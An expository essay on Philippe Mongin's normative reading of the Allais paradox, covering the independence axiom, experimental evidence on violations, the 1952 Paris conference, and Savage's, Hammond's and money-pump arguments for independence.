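# Mongin on the Allais paradox and the independence axiom

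## The Allais paradox, the independence axiom and the usual reading

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952 and published in 1953. Many people choose in a way that contradicts expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Economists mostly teach this as evidence that real people do not choose as the theory predicts. In *The Allais paradox* (2019), the philosopher of economics Philippe Mongin argued that Allais was instead asking what a rational person may choose, and that he cared less about consistency among the choices than about the rationality of the person making them. Mongin wanted decision theorists to return to that question.

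Both readings rest on the same small piece of mathematics.

### Three axioms about lotteries

A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A coin toss for 10 euros is a lottery, and so is 10 euros for sure, which has a single outcome with probability 1. According to the expected utility hypothesis, each outcome x has a utility, a number u(x), and an agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

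Utility need not be proportional to money. If a second million matters much less to someone than the first, their u flattens out as the sums grow, and they will turn down many gambles that pay more on average than a safe option while still maximizing expected utility. Ordinary caution is therefore consistent with the hypothesis, so Allais needed a stronger objection.

The formula goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from conditions on preferences, and other writers soon produced variants. Mongin uses a 1952 version by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, which has three axioms. Ordering means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and that if they like p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, they like p at least as much as r. Continuity means that if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r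 is exactly as good as q, which rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes.

Independence is the axiom in dispute. Write p ≽ q for "the agent likes p at least as much as q", and αp + (1−α)r for the lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. Then, for all lotteries p, q and r and every α strictly between 0 and 1:

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r

Someone who prefers a trip to Rome to a trip to Oslo should also prefer a coin toss between Rome and staying at home to one between Oslo and staying at home. The chance of staying at home is the same either way, so it should not affect the comparison.

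An agent's preferences satisfy all three axioms exactly when the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility for some function u. So if no such function fits an agent's choices, the agent violates at least one of the axioms.

### The four lotteries

Allais posed one choice between A and B and another between C and D. The prizes are in millions of old francs, and the entries are probabilities.

| Lottery | 500 | 100 | 0 |
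|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

*How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 100 million old francs are worth about 3.25 million US dollars today. The Allais choices are A over B and D over C. Allais thought that a very prudent person would make the first choice because A guarantees a fortune, and the second because C and D will both probably pay nothing and D's prize is five times as big.

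No utility function fits them. If the agent prefers A to B, then

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

and taking 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

If the agent prefers D to C, then

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0)

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100),

which is the same inequality turned round. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of u, not even that more money is better. With numbers, set u(0) at 0 and u(500) at 1. Choosing A over B then requires u(100) to be above 10/11, and choosing D over C requires it to be below 10/11. A very cautious agent can choose A and C, and a bolder one B and D. Choosing A and D is inconsistent with the hypothesis, and so is the opposite combination, B and C.

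So far the contradiction touches the expected utility hypothesis as a whole. To direct it at independence, Mongin introduces an auxiliary lottery L, which pays 500 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Since 0.11 × 10/11 is 0.10 and 0.11 × 1/11 is 0.01, the four lotteries become mixtures:

- A: 100 with probability 0.11, and 100 with probability 0.89
- B: L with probability 0.11, and 100 with probability 0.89
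- C: 100 with probability 0.11, and 0 with probability 0.89
- D: L with probability 0.11, and 0 with probability 0.89

A and B now differ only in whether the 0.11 branch holds 100 or L, and so do C and D. By independence, what the 0.89 branch holds is irrelevant, so an agent who prefers A to B must prefer 100 to L, and an agent who prefers D to C must prefer L to 100. Ordering is needed only to rule out strictly preferring each of two things to the other, and continuity isn't needed, so independence seems to be the axiom at fault.

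Allais wrote B as a single draw, but the rewritten B is a draw that may give the agent a ticket for another draw. Treating the two as one option requires a further assumption, the principle of compound lotteries, which holds that a lottery over lotteries is the same option as the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. Mongin states this principle separately because it is easy to miss. Most axiom systems build it into their notation, where αp + (1−α)r is just another list of probabilities. He also suspects that splitting A's certain 100 into two branches of 100 may not be neutral either.

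Independence is closely related to Savage's sure-thing principle, which concerns options that assign an outcome to each state of the world, such as rain or no rain, and need not come with probabilities. Under this principle, an agent choosing between two such options should ignore any states in which they give the same result. The two conditions are not mathematically equivalent. Allais's lotteries list probabilities but no states, so they bear directly on independence. To apply the sure-thing principle, one must first lay them out over a common set of states, as Savage did in his reply to the paradox. Allais confused the two conditions. He aimed the paradox at "Savage's independence principle", then used a different counterexample, now mostly forgotten, to attack a condition of Paul Samuelson's that is in fact close to the independence axiom. Savage was not careful about the difference either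 in his 1952 paper with Friedman.

### From argument to experiment

Allais was also the first to collect data. Later in 1952 he gave a long questionnaire to selected correspondents and members of his Paris seminar. Most of it measured their utility functions, but it also included the paradox. When he published some of the findings in 1979, he reported that 46 percent of the answers to the paradox violated expected utility. The figure is a weak measurement, since Allais followed no sampling principle and reported it almost in passing.

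Proper experiments were slow to appear, and Mongin counts five important ones between 1968 and 1979, all small. Violation rates mostly lay between 27 and 42 percent. The exception was 61 percent, in the 1979 paper in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory, their alternative to expected utility. Their first choice was between 2,400 Israeli pounds for sure and a lottery paying 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66 and otherwise nothing. Their second was between a 0.34 chance of 2,400 and a 0.33 chance of 2,500. In the first choice 82 percent took the sure sum, in the second 83 percent took the chance of 2,500, and 61 percent did both. Mongin thinks the numbers were artfully chosen and the rate is less representative than the others.

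Mongin nonetheless dates the usual reading to this paper. Earlier experimenters had found nearly as much, and some had asked their subjects for reasons. In Mongin's view, Kahneman and Tversky differed by treating the paradox purely as evidence against a hypothesis about behaviour, without considering whether the Allais choices might be reasonable. From then on, the paradox served mainly to refute expected utility empirically and to prompt new theories.

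There are now two rival descriptions of the paradox. The certainty effect is the tendency to give outcomes that are certain more weight than outcomes that are only probable. The common consequence effect is the tendency to choose the safer of two lotteries when both share a good outcome with some probability, but the riskier one when a worse outcome replaces the shared one. Allais's numbers fit both descriptions. But in one of the five studies, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson still found violations after replacing the certain option with suitable uncertain ones, so the certainty effect cannot explain every violation.

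### How robust the finding is

Mongin's claim that the paradox has "an empirical robustness that is difficult to challenge" now looks too strong. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the top one, as in Kahneman and Tversky's version.

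The size of the prizes matters a lot. Blavatskyy and colleagues tabulate several experiments by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller. In the laboratory, 29 percent of subjects made the Allais choices when the prizes were Allais's imaginary millions, compared with 7 percent when the prizes were real and the largest was worth about 28 dollars.

Experiments with real prizes had nearly always used small sums, whereas Allais specified sums that are large relative to the player's wealth, so these experiments could not establish that people follow expected utility whenever the money is real. Gneezy and colleagues therefore ran the test with students in Nairobi, some of whom could win 50,000 Kenyan shillings, about 400 dollars and several months' income for most of them. Others played for a hundredth of that. Each student playing for real money made just one choice, so the measure is the share choosing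 A over B in one group minus the share choosing C over D in another. Expected utility implies a difference of zero, apart from noise. The difference was 9.8 percentage points with the small prizes and 24.1 with the large ones. It was 30.8 when the large prizes were hypothetical, which was not significantly different from the result with real large prizes. Higher stakes made the violations more common, as Allais would have expected, and the similar results for real and hypothetical large prizes make the older hypothetical studies more credible.

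Another worry is noise, since people often answer the same question differently on different occasions. If errors are more likely in one pair of lotteries than in the other, a population of expected utility maximizers could produce a lopsided pattern that resembles a real effect. The debate has centred on the related common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure sum to a risky larger one but switch when both probabilities are reduced by the same factor. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, counted the effect only where majorities chose in opposite directions in the two pairs, a criterion that remains valid under many models of noise. They found the effect in 41 percent of 143 experiments and its reverse in 7 percent.

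The best evidence against the noise explanation of the common consequence effect comes from Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*. They had 115 students in Zurich make 198 choices each, with every pair of lotteries appearing eleven times, and recorded how long each choice took. Because people decide faster when one option is clearly better for them, combining response times with choice frequencies often allowed the researchers to identify a person's preference without assuming any particular form of noise. Both effects appeared frequently among these preferences, so at least some people really do have the preferences that Allais described.

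Those preferences may not extend far beyond Allais's numbers. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested 2,102 people online on twenty combinations of probabilities. They found a small common consequence effect near Allais's values. When they lowered the chance of winning in the lottery corresponding to L (10/11 in Allais's case), the effect shrank and then turned into a substantial reverse effect.

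The reversal also conflicts with expected utility, because choosing B and C violates independence just as choosing A and D does. In the experiment with the strongest reversal in Blavatskyy and colleagues' table, 56 percent of subjects made the reverse choices, 3 percent made the Allais choices, and only 41 percent chose consistently with the theory. Both the direction and the number of violations vary greatly with the design.

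### Which assumption fails

Even a perfectly replicated violation does not show which assumption has failed, because the derivation with L used both independence and the principle of compound lotteries. Someone who makes the Allais choices may reject independence. They may instead accept it for two-stage lotteries but not regard B, as a single draw, as the same thing as its two-stage version. Or both assumptions may fail. The choices among A, B, C and D are identical in all three cases. Mongin compares this to a problem that the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem raised about physics, where an experiment can refute a set of hypotheses without showing which of them is false.

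Changing how the lotteries are presented gives some evidence on the question. In a 1989 experiment that Blavatskyy and colleagues include, John Conlisk gave the usual version to 236 subjects, and 44 percent made the Allais choices. When he set the lotteries out in stages, so that the common part was visible, only 11 percent of 212 subjects did, and 17 percent made the reverse choices. We would expect roughly this result if many people respect independence when they can see the mixture but fail to treat the staged and simple lotteries as equivalent. The result does not settle the question, because a staged presentation may also just be easier to think about and so lead to fewer mistakes.

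Most decision theorists have continued to blame independence for the paradox. Mongin suspects this is mainly because alternatives to expected utility are easier to work out mathematically if one keeps the principle of compound lotteries, or something like it, and gives up independence. Uzi Segal, in 1990, was one of the few to keep independence and give up the compound lotteries principle instead.

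## What Allais argued, according to Mongin

For six days in May 1952, economists, statisticians and mathematicians met in Paris to discuss the theory of risk. Nearly all the Americans present defended the expected utility hypothesis, and Allais came to call its defenders the American school. He led a much smaller opposition, consisting essentially of himself and two French engineers, Massé and Morlat. The published proceedings include the discussions as well as the papers, and Mongin used them to establish what the two sides disagreed about just before the paradox appeared.

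### The 1952 conference

Jacob Marschak, one of the American economists, began by saying that the hypothesis was "too rigid" as a description of behaviour unless theorists allowed for randomness in people's choices. Without that change, he defended it only as a norm. Savage presented his axioms as principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene", and said that real behaviour would sometimes agree with them. Allais replied that Savage had conceded that his theory did not apply to real people, and Savage did not object. Samuelson, more bluntly, called the hypothesis "rather insignificant" for explaining how real people behave, but said he would defend its normative interest. Only Friedman made a sustained effort to turn the discussion to empirical generalizations, and his paper drew a few terse comments. Allais could then frame the debate as he wanted. He told the meeting that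 the problem lay "here and nowhere else", in whether a rational man should follow the hypothesis.

These exchanges contradict the common account that the early followers of von Neumann and Morgenstern took expected utility as a description of behaviour, and retreated to the claim that people ought to maximize it only after running into Allais's counterexamples. That account makes the normative defence look like an excuse for a failed prediction, but Marschak and Samuelson had taken the normative position before the paradox was in circulation. The account fits Savage a little better, since he treated the hypothesis as plainly empirical in a 1948 paper with Friedman and as a norm in his 1954 book. But his Paris paper shows that he had largely changed his mind by May 1952.

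The change may have begun two years earlier. Moscati (2016), in *How economists came to accept expected utility theory*, reconstructs it from letters that Samuelson, Savage, Friedman and Marschak exchanged between May and September 1950. During that correspondence, Samuelson, whom Moscati calls a severe critic of the theory at the start, came to accept it, and Savage revised his original reasons for supporting it.

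The proceedings do not mention the paradox. Allais wrote it up that summer in a long memoir, which the editor printed in the same volume as the conference papers, and many readers have assumed that he presented it at the conference. He did try one or more choice problems on Savage in private, and Savage made choices that violated his own theory. Jallais, Pradier and Teira write in *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions* that this happened over lunch. Historians generally think the paradox was among those problems.

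But Morlat did present a counterexample of the same kind during the discussion. He asked his listeners to choose between P and Q, and then between R and S. The entries are probabilities.

| Option | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Q | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |
| S | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

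Moving from P to Q adds one percentage point to the risk of death and turns an even chance of 2,000 francs into an even chance of a million. Moving from R to S does the same, so an expected utility maximizer who prefers P must also prefer R. Morlat reported that many people with a reputation for being reasonable chose P and S. When the risk of death is already about one half, another percentage point seems to make little difference. He added that he did not find these choices unreasonable, so he too was talking about what a sensible person may do.

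During the conference, Allais mostly argued in abstract and mathematical terms, and Savage and Samuelson did not concede. Mongin conjectures that Allais turned to counterexamples as a last resort, after more conventional arguments had failed.

### The argument in four steps

The best-known statement of the paradox is in Allais's (1953) article *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* ("The Behaviour of the Rational Man in the Face of Risk"). Mongin finds a four-step argument in the article and is surprised that decision theorists have paid so little attention to this argument.

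Allais starts from the claim that the expected utility hypothesis is false of real people, which his opponents had largely conceded in Paris. This alone makes the usual reading of the paradox odd, because Allais would have had no reason to construct an elaborate refutation of a hypothesis he thought nobody believed.

The remaining question is whether the hypothesis holds for a rational person. Allais's second step is to argue that an axiom system cannot settle this, because one can still ask why a rational person should satisfy the axioms. Samuelson had said something similar at the conference. Guala (1999), in *Economics and the Laboratory*, quotes Samuelson's remark that pure deduction can no more settle a dispute about axioms than a dispute about tastes.

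In the third step Allais offers a minimal definition of rationality under risk. A rational person can rank the options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they are available, and respects stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance for some level. Someone who prefers the dominated lottery gives up better chances and gets nothing in return. Allais claims that these three requirements do not entail the expected utility hypothesis.

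A simple rule, of a kind that theorists developed some thirty years later, proves him right. Suppose the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million are 0, 1 and 2. Each level adds one unit, so expected utility is the chance of getting at least 100 million plus the chance of getting 500 million. The rule squares each of these chances before adding them.

- A: 1² + 0² = 1
- B: 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
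- C: 0.11² + 0² = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02

An agent who follows this rule makes the Allais choices. The rule gives every lottery a single score, so its ranking is consistent. It uses the stated probabilities. It also respects dominance. A dominating lottery has a higher chance of reaching at least one level and at least as high a chance of reaching every other, and a larger chance has a larger square. The agent therefore meets all three of Allais's requirements but violates the expected utility hypothesis.

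The violation occurs because the value the rule gives to an extra hundredth of probability depends on the starting probability, whereas under expected utility it would be the same in both choices. Raising the chance of winning at least 100 million from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.0199 to the score, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only 0.0021. In both choices, the agent weighs that hundredth against a 0.10 chance of the top prize, which is worth 0.01. The agent therefore prefers the extra hundredth when it makes winning certain, but prefers the chance of the top prize in the other choice.

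The example also shows that independence is a stronger requirement than dominance. Allais distinguished the two, which Friedman and Savage had confused in 1948. Anyone who confuses them will think that rejecting independence means accepting dominated lotteries.

The third step is logically valid, but a defender of expected utility can reject Allais's definition and say that independence belongs on the list. Allais could answer that his list assumes less than the defender's, but that would not show that it assumes enough. Mongin thinks that Allais foresaw this objection and added the fourth step to meet it.

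The fourth step, where the paradox comes in, is to look at how rational people actually choose, which Allais called "the experimental definition of rationality". According to Allais, prudent people who know the probability calculus and are generally regarded as rational choose A and D. Their choices support the expected utility hypothesis no better than the minimal definition does.

Allais did not state his final conclusion clearly, and Mongin distinguishes a weak version, that a rational person may sometimes depart from expected utility, from a strong one, that a rational person sometimes must. Allais seems to have wanted both. He wrote that a rational individual need not follow the expected utility hypothesis, and also that some implications of his opponents' principle could be "entirely irrational in some psychological situations".

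### Two reasons for the Allais choices

The choices need reasons, or the fourth step is only an appeal to the habits of respected people. Allais gave two reasons, and the obvious one is that A is certain, so a very prudent person will accept its 100 million instead of B's average of 139 million. The second choice offers no guarantee, so the same person can compare average winnings, which are 11 million for C and 50 million for D.

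Allais's other reason is that the chances in a lottery can complement one another, so a person should judge them together. A and C both include an 11% chance of winning 100 million. In A, the other 89% also brings 100 million, so the 11% makes the prize certain. In C, the other 89% brings nothing, so the person has only an 11% chance of winning anything. Allais thought that a person could reasonably value that 11% chance differently in the two lotteries, which independence does not allow.

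Allais presented the second reason in connection with a different counterexample, and some of his later texts leave it out. Mongin finds it less natural than the appeal to certainty because it compares A with C, which nobody in the paradox has to choose between. People are more likely to think of it afterwards, when justifying their choices. It also assumes that A is the same option as its two-part version, and so relies on the principle of compound lotteries. But it is more general, since it also applies where no option is certain, as in MacCrimmon and Larsson's experiment.

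Mongin thinks the two reasons are genuine but establish only the weak conclusion. When economists call choices rational, they usually mean that the choices are consistent with one another, a formal requirement that leaves open what a person cares about. A standard economist who thinks that rational choices must maximize some utility function will not say that rationality requires the function to flatten out as the sums grow. Similarly, consistency neither forbids nor requires giving extra weight to certainty or to the way chances combine. The minimal definition leads to the same result, because a definition too weak to require expected utility is also too weak to require anyone to violate it.

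The weak conclusion would still have been a serious result in 1952, since Samuelson had claimed at the conference that the axioms follow from the idea of rationality under risk. One reasonable person choosing A and D is enough to refute this claim. But that person's choice gives no reason to criticize someone who chooses A and C.

### The rationality of the agent

Mongin thinks Allais had a further argument that almost none of his readers noticed. When Allais discusses his counterexamples, he repeatedly describes the people who choose as "very prudent", "both reasonable and prudent", or rational by general consent. Allais's rational man considers everything relevant and will not change his mind later, even when an opponent challenges him, and he can do this across many choices. Allais offered himself as an example. Mongin uses these descriptions to define the rational man as someone who tries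 to bring his particular choices under general rules of conduct that he is prepared to answer for.

This is also a kind of consistency, but it holds between people's choices and their reasons, whereas the economist's kind concerns the choices alone. Suppose two people both choose A and D. One follows a rule of taking a guaranteed fortune when one is offered and otherwise comparing average winnings. The other misread B and guessed between C and D. No test of the choices alone can distinguish them, but on Mongin's definition only the first person is rational.

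Prudence is not part of this definition. Mongin reads Allais as using the word for an inclination to take precautions against harm, which a rational person may or may not have. This is different from risk aversion in the technical sense, the caution that expected utility allows for, which could not produce the Allais choices.

For an agent who has adopted certainty and complementarity as rules, they are actual reasons for choosing A and D, not merely possible ones. This makes the strong conclusion possible, though Mongin adds the condition that the agent's rules must permit only the Allais choices. The first person's rule meets this condition because it requires A in the first choice and D in the second.

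Many of the rules that theorists later proposed as alternatives to expected utility, such as squaring the chances, do not meet this requirement. If utility is proportional to money, so that 0, 100 and 500 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 5, then B scores 0.9801 + 4 × 0.01, or 1.0201, and beats A, which scores 1. D still beats C, so the agent chooses B and D, as many expected utility maximizers would. Because the agent's choices depend on the utilities, squaring the chances allows the Allais choices but does not require them.

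Even where the condition holds, the result is less sweeping than "strong" suggests. It shows that some rational people would go wrong by their own rules if they obeyed expected utility. By the same standard, someone who has sincerely adopted independence as a rule would go wrong by choosing A and D, and Savage judged his own first answers this way. Mongin's definition also requires only that people be prepared to answer for their rules, without specifying what counts as a good enough answer. A defender of expected utility can therefore accept that people whose rules conflict with it are consistent and still think those rules are bad.

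### How well the reading holds up

Mongin claims that Allais used the paradox to attack a norm, and the proceedings, the title of the 1953 article and the order of its argument all show this. Mongin's other claim, about the rationality of the agent, depends much more on interpretation.

Mongin was not the first to make the normative claim. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) describes the encounter between Allais and Savage as being about the normative standing of independence. In *The logic of normative falsification* (2001), Guala argued that the paradox came to count as genuine refuting evidence partly because of a dispute about what makes a decision rational. Guala had worked on the same theme in his doctoral thesis, which Mongin co-supervised. In *Le paradoxe d'Allais* (2014), an earlier French version of his article, Mongin acknowledged that Guala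 had criticized his first paper on the subject, from 1988, with good historical arguments.

The two still disagree about the sequence of events. In the thesis, Guala holds that economists took expected utility mainly as a description until the paradox led them to defend it as a norm. He says that Allais, though "primarily interested in the descriptive value" of the theory, then followed them in debating it as a norm. The thesis also contains evidence against this chronology. Guala lists Marschak in 1950 and Kenneth Arrow in 1951 among those who had already interpreted the theory normatively, and he describes Savage's conference paper as normative from the start.

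Guala has a better case about Allais's interests, since Allais plainly wanted to explain behaviour too. The title of the 1952 memoir refers to the foundations of a "positive" theory of choice under risk, one that describes how people choose, and Allais regretted having to cut part of it from the article. But the paradox belongs to the memoir's critique of the American school.

Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, goes further than Guala. He argues that Allais and Samuelson both regarded every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute directly, while Savage and Friedman took axioms to be general characterizations, and that the two sides therefore never found common ground. Heukelom draws on the letters between Allais and Savage, which may well show sides of Allais that the conference record does not. Grouping Allais with Samuelson fits Samuelson's position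 in early 1950. It is harder to reconcile with his position in May 1952, when he gave up the empirical claim but went on defending the axiom, or with Allais's statement to the conference that the only problem was what a rational man should do.

Mongin says that his interpretation of Allais on the rationality of the agent involves "reading between the lines" and "extrapolating from these hints", and he doubts that Allais worked through all the points needed for the strong conclusion. He also admits that he has no easy solution to a difficulty with one of the hints. Allais's minimal definition makes the use of objective probabilities part of rationality, yet Allais elsewhere writes of people who are rational and also know the probability calculus, as if these were separate qualities. In a later reply to a critic, *Bref addendum sur la « conception expérimentale de la rationalité »* (2017),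 Mongin described his related view, that behaviour can be evidence about norms, as "an uncommon conception" that he had attributed to Allais and to MacCrimmon and Larsson.

The same hints can support another reading. Jallais and colleagues place Allais in a tradition that begins with Daniel Bernoulli, who recommended his formula partly because experienced merchants and insurers already chose as it prescribed. Condorcet objected in the 1780s that successful merchants did not choose that way, and on this reading Allais made the same objection to the American school. He argued that we should imitate the people with the best record in risky decisions, and that those people do not maximize expected utility. This argument rests largely on their reputation for good judgement, which Mongin treats as only a fallible sign of who is rational. Mongin doubts that the texts support this reading. Allais's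 phrase about people who are rational by general consent does fit it quite naturally, but his insistence on standing by one's choices against an opponent fits Mongin's reading better.

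## Arguments that a coherent agent must obey independence

Even if a person's general rule requires choosing A and D, a defender of expected utility can still call it a bad rule. Samuelson and Savage objected that such a rule gives weight to something that cannot matter. Later writers added that anyone who follows it can end up paying money and getting nothing in return.

### Crossing out what the options share

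Samuelson argued at the Paris conference that an agent who prefers p to q should choose a mixture of p and r over a mixture of q and r in the same proportions. If the agent ends up with r, the choice made no difference. Otherwise, the agent gets p or q, and it prefers p. On this argument, the shared 89 percent branch in Allais's problems should not affect the agent's choice.

The argument is persuasive largely because only one branch of a lottery will occur. Milk can change how much someone wants coffee, because they drink the two together, but nobody receives both branches.

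According to Mongin, Allais was the only participant to notice that Samuelson's argument turns one choice into a sequence. Samuelson infers what the agent should want now from what it would want after part of the uncertainty is resolved. Allais objected that reasoning from the later moment "eliminates an essential component", the way the chances in a lottery complement one another. Samuelson's argument works only if a lottery has no value beyond what its branches would be worth once the agent reached them, which Allais denied.

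Savage gave a more concrete version in his 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*. He imagined 100 equally likely tickets and assigned a prize to each ticket under each of the four lotteries. His prizes were in dollars, but in the same proportions as Allais's, so they appear here in millions of old francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
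| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, both problems offer the same choice between 100 on each of tickets 1 to 11, and 500 on each of tickets 2 to 11 with nothing on ticket 1. So someone who takes the 100 in one problem should take it in the other.

In 1972 Ole Hagen pointed out that Savage had picked a convenient layout. D's ten winning tickets could just as well be numbers 91 to 100:

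| Option | Tickets 1–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The probabilities are the same as before, but C and D now have the same outcome only on tickets 12 to 90. Removing those leaves 21 tickets, and the problem no longer matches the choice between A and B. Allais adopted this reply in 1979. Mongin accepts it, calls Savage's reasoning specious, and criticizes Samuelson for the same reason, since he also assumed that the shared part of two lotteries falls on the same event.

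That verdict seems too harsh. If the agent cares only about prizes and their probabilities, Hagen's D and Savage's D are the same option to it, so its preferences must be the same under both layouts. If crossing out is legitimate in Savage's layout, that one layout is enough for his argument, even though the argument cannot be made in Hagen's.

Hagen's reply works for an agent who cares which tickets win. Someone who will look up what their ticket would have paid under the other option, and regret it, has a reason to distinguish the two versions of D. But this defence is awkward for Allais, because he stated his lotteries purely as probabilities and his minimal definition of rationality requires people to use those probabilities. He does better to return to his answer to Samuelson and reject the crossing-out itself, by arguing that the 89 shared tickets are what makes A certain.

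Savage had tried the argument on himself. Over lunch he had chosen A and D, but after laying out the tickets he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his first answers. In *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) ask whether this was reasoning. They start from the philosopher John Broome's puzzle that believing rationality requires something of you does not obviously give you a way to reason yourself into doing it. They conclude that Savage escapes the puzzle because he reasoned from a way of looking at the gambles rather than from a premise about what rationality requires. His case therefore shows that a person can come to satisfy the axiom by thinking.

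Dietrich and colleagues deny that the episode entitles economists to diagnose errors in other people's choices, because finding that someone's preferences conflict does not show which preference is mistaken. Savage resolved the conflict by giving up D, but a bolder person could cross out the same tickets and give up A instead.

### The sequential argument and the money pump

The more recent defence, a result Peter Hammond published in 1988, makes the sequence explicit. Kendiukhov (2026) argues against the axiom in *On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, but considers Hammond's result the best case for it.

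Hammond's argument uses two principles. *Following one's plans* means that an agent later makes the choices it planned in advance. *Looking only ahead* means that the agent considers only what can still happen. Decision theorists call these principles dynamic consistency and consequentialism, though the second is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name.

Suppose an agent prefers p to q. With probability α it will get to choose between them, and otherwise it will receive r. If it gets to choose, it can no longer receive r, so an agent that considers only what is still possible will choose p. If the agent also follows its plans, it must have planned to choose p. That plan amounts to αp + (1−α)r, and the plan to choose q amounts to αq + (1−α)r, so the agent prefers the first mixture to the second, as independence requires.

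Treating a plan as a lottery relies on the principle of compound lotteries, so someone who rejects that principle can still choose A and D. Anyone who accepts it must give up one of Hammond's two principles to violate independence, and a money pump shows how they can lose money by doing so.

Suppose an agent makes the Allais choices, accepts the principle of compound lotteries and holds C, which pays 100 if a particular event with probability 0.11 occurs and nothing otherwise. Suppose it also prefers a sure 100 to L, the lottery with a 10/11 chance of 500, and would pay 1 million to act on either preference.

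1. Before the draw, the agent pays 1 to receive L instead of 100 if the event occurs. This turns C into D, which it prefers.
2. If the event occurs, the agent holds L. It pays another 1 to swap L for a sure 100.

The agent ends with 98 if the event occurs and −1 if it does not. If it had kept C, it would have ended with 100 or 0.

The preference for a sure 100 over L is a separate assumption, because deriving it from the choice of A over B would require independence. But the opposite preference leads to the same problem. The rule of squaring the chances, which produced the Allais choices earlier, scores L at 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, and a sure 100 at 1. An agent that follows this rule and holds B will pay a small sum to replace L with 100 in the 11 percent event, since that turns B into A. If the event occurs, the agent will pay again to get L back.

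How much an agent loses depends on how it deals with its own future choices. A naive chooser considers each offer on its own and pays twice. A foresighted chooser, usually called "sophisticated", predicts its later choices and plans around them. When it holds C, it sees that it would later swap L back for 100 and so gain nothing from the first payment, so it declines the offer and keeps C.

Kendiukhov at first wrote that foresight makes an agent immune to money pumps, but added a correction after the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments. On the usual definition, an agent falls for a money pump if it pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what offers were coming. The foresighted chooser does this if the example is changed slightly. Suppose it already holds D and knows that, if the event occurs, someone will offer it a sure 100 for L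 plus a payment of 1. It foresees that it will accept, which would leave it with 99 or 0, slightly worse than C. It would rather pay 1 to keep D, so it pays 1 now to cancel the offer, even though it could have kept D for free by turning the offer down.

A resolute chooser, which Edward McClennen defended in 1990, picks the best plan for the whole sequence and carries it out. If it starts with C, it pays 1 for L and refuses to swap when the event occurs, so it ends with D minus the 1 it was willing to pay. If it starts with D, it pays nothing and ignores the later offer. This supports Kendiukhov's main logical point. Hammond's two principles together imply independence, but following one's plans is enough to avoid these losses.

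### May an agent look back?

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the expected utility axioms as requirements of rationality and devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. Thornley summarizes the objection as a dilemma. Under its original preferences, the resolute agent prefers a sure 100 to L when the event occurs. If it still has that preference but keeps L, it acts against its preference at the moment of choice, which looks irrational. If it now prefers L, it avoids the loss only by abandoning the preferences that resolute choice was supposed to defend.

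Mark Machina answered the sequential argument in 1989 by rejecting the idea that an agent should look only ahead, using the Allais paradox to show why. On his view, an agent that has escaped an 89 percent risk of getting nothing may still take that risk into account. Before the draw, such an agent wanted L if it escaped the risk, and it still wants L afterwards, so it can choose L without willpower or a change of mind. It prefers a sure 100 to L only when it has not first run that risk. Mongin suggests, "with some generosity", that Allais's answer to Samuelson anticipates this position.

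Machina's reply implies that two people with the same tastes and identical prospects can reasonably make different choices. Suppose each holds a ticket for L and can swap it for a sure 100, but one got the ticket by way of D and the other received it as a gift. On Machina's view, one may keep the ticket while the other swaps it. A defender of independence will ask why the past risk should matter when it can no longer affect what either person gets.

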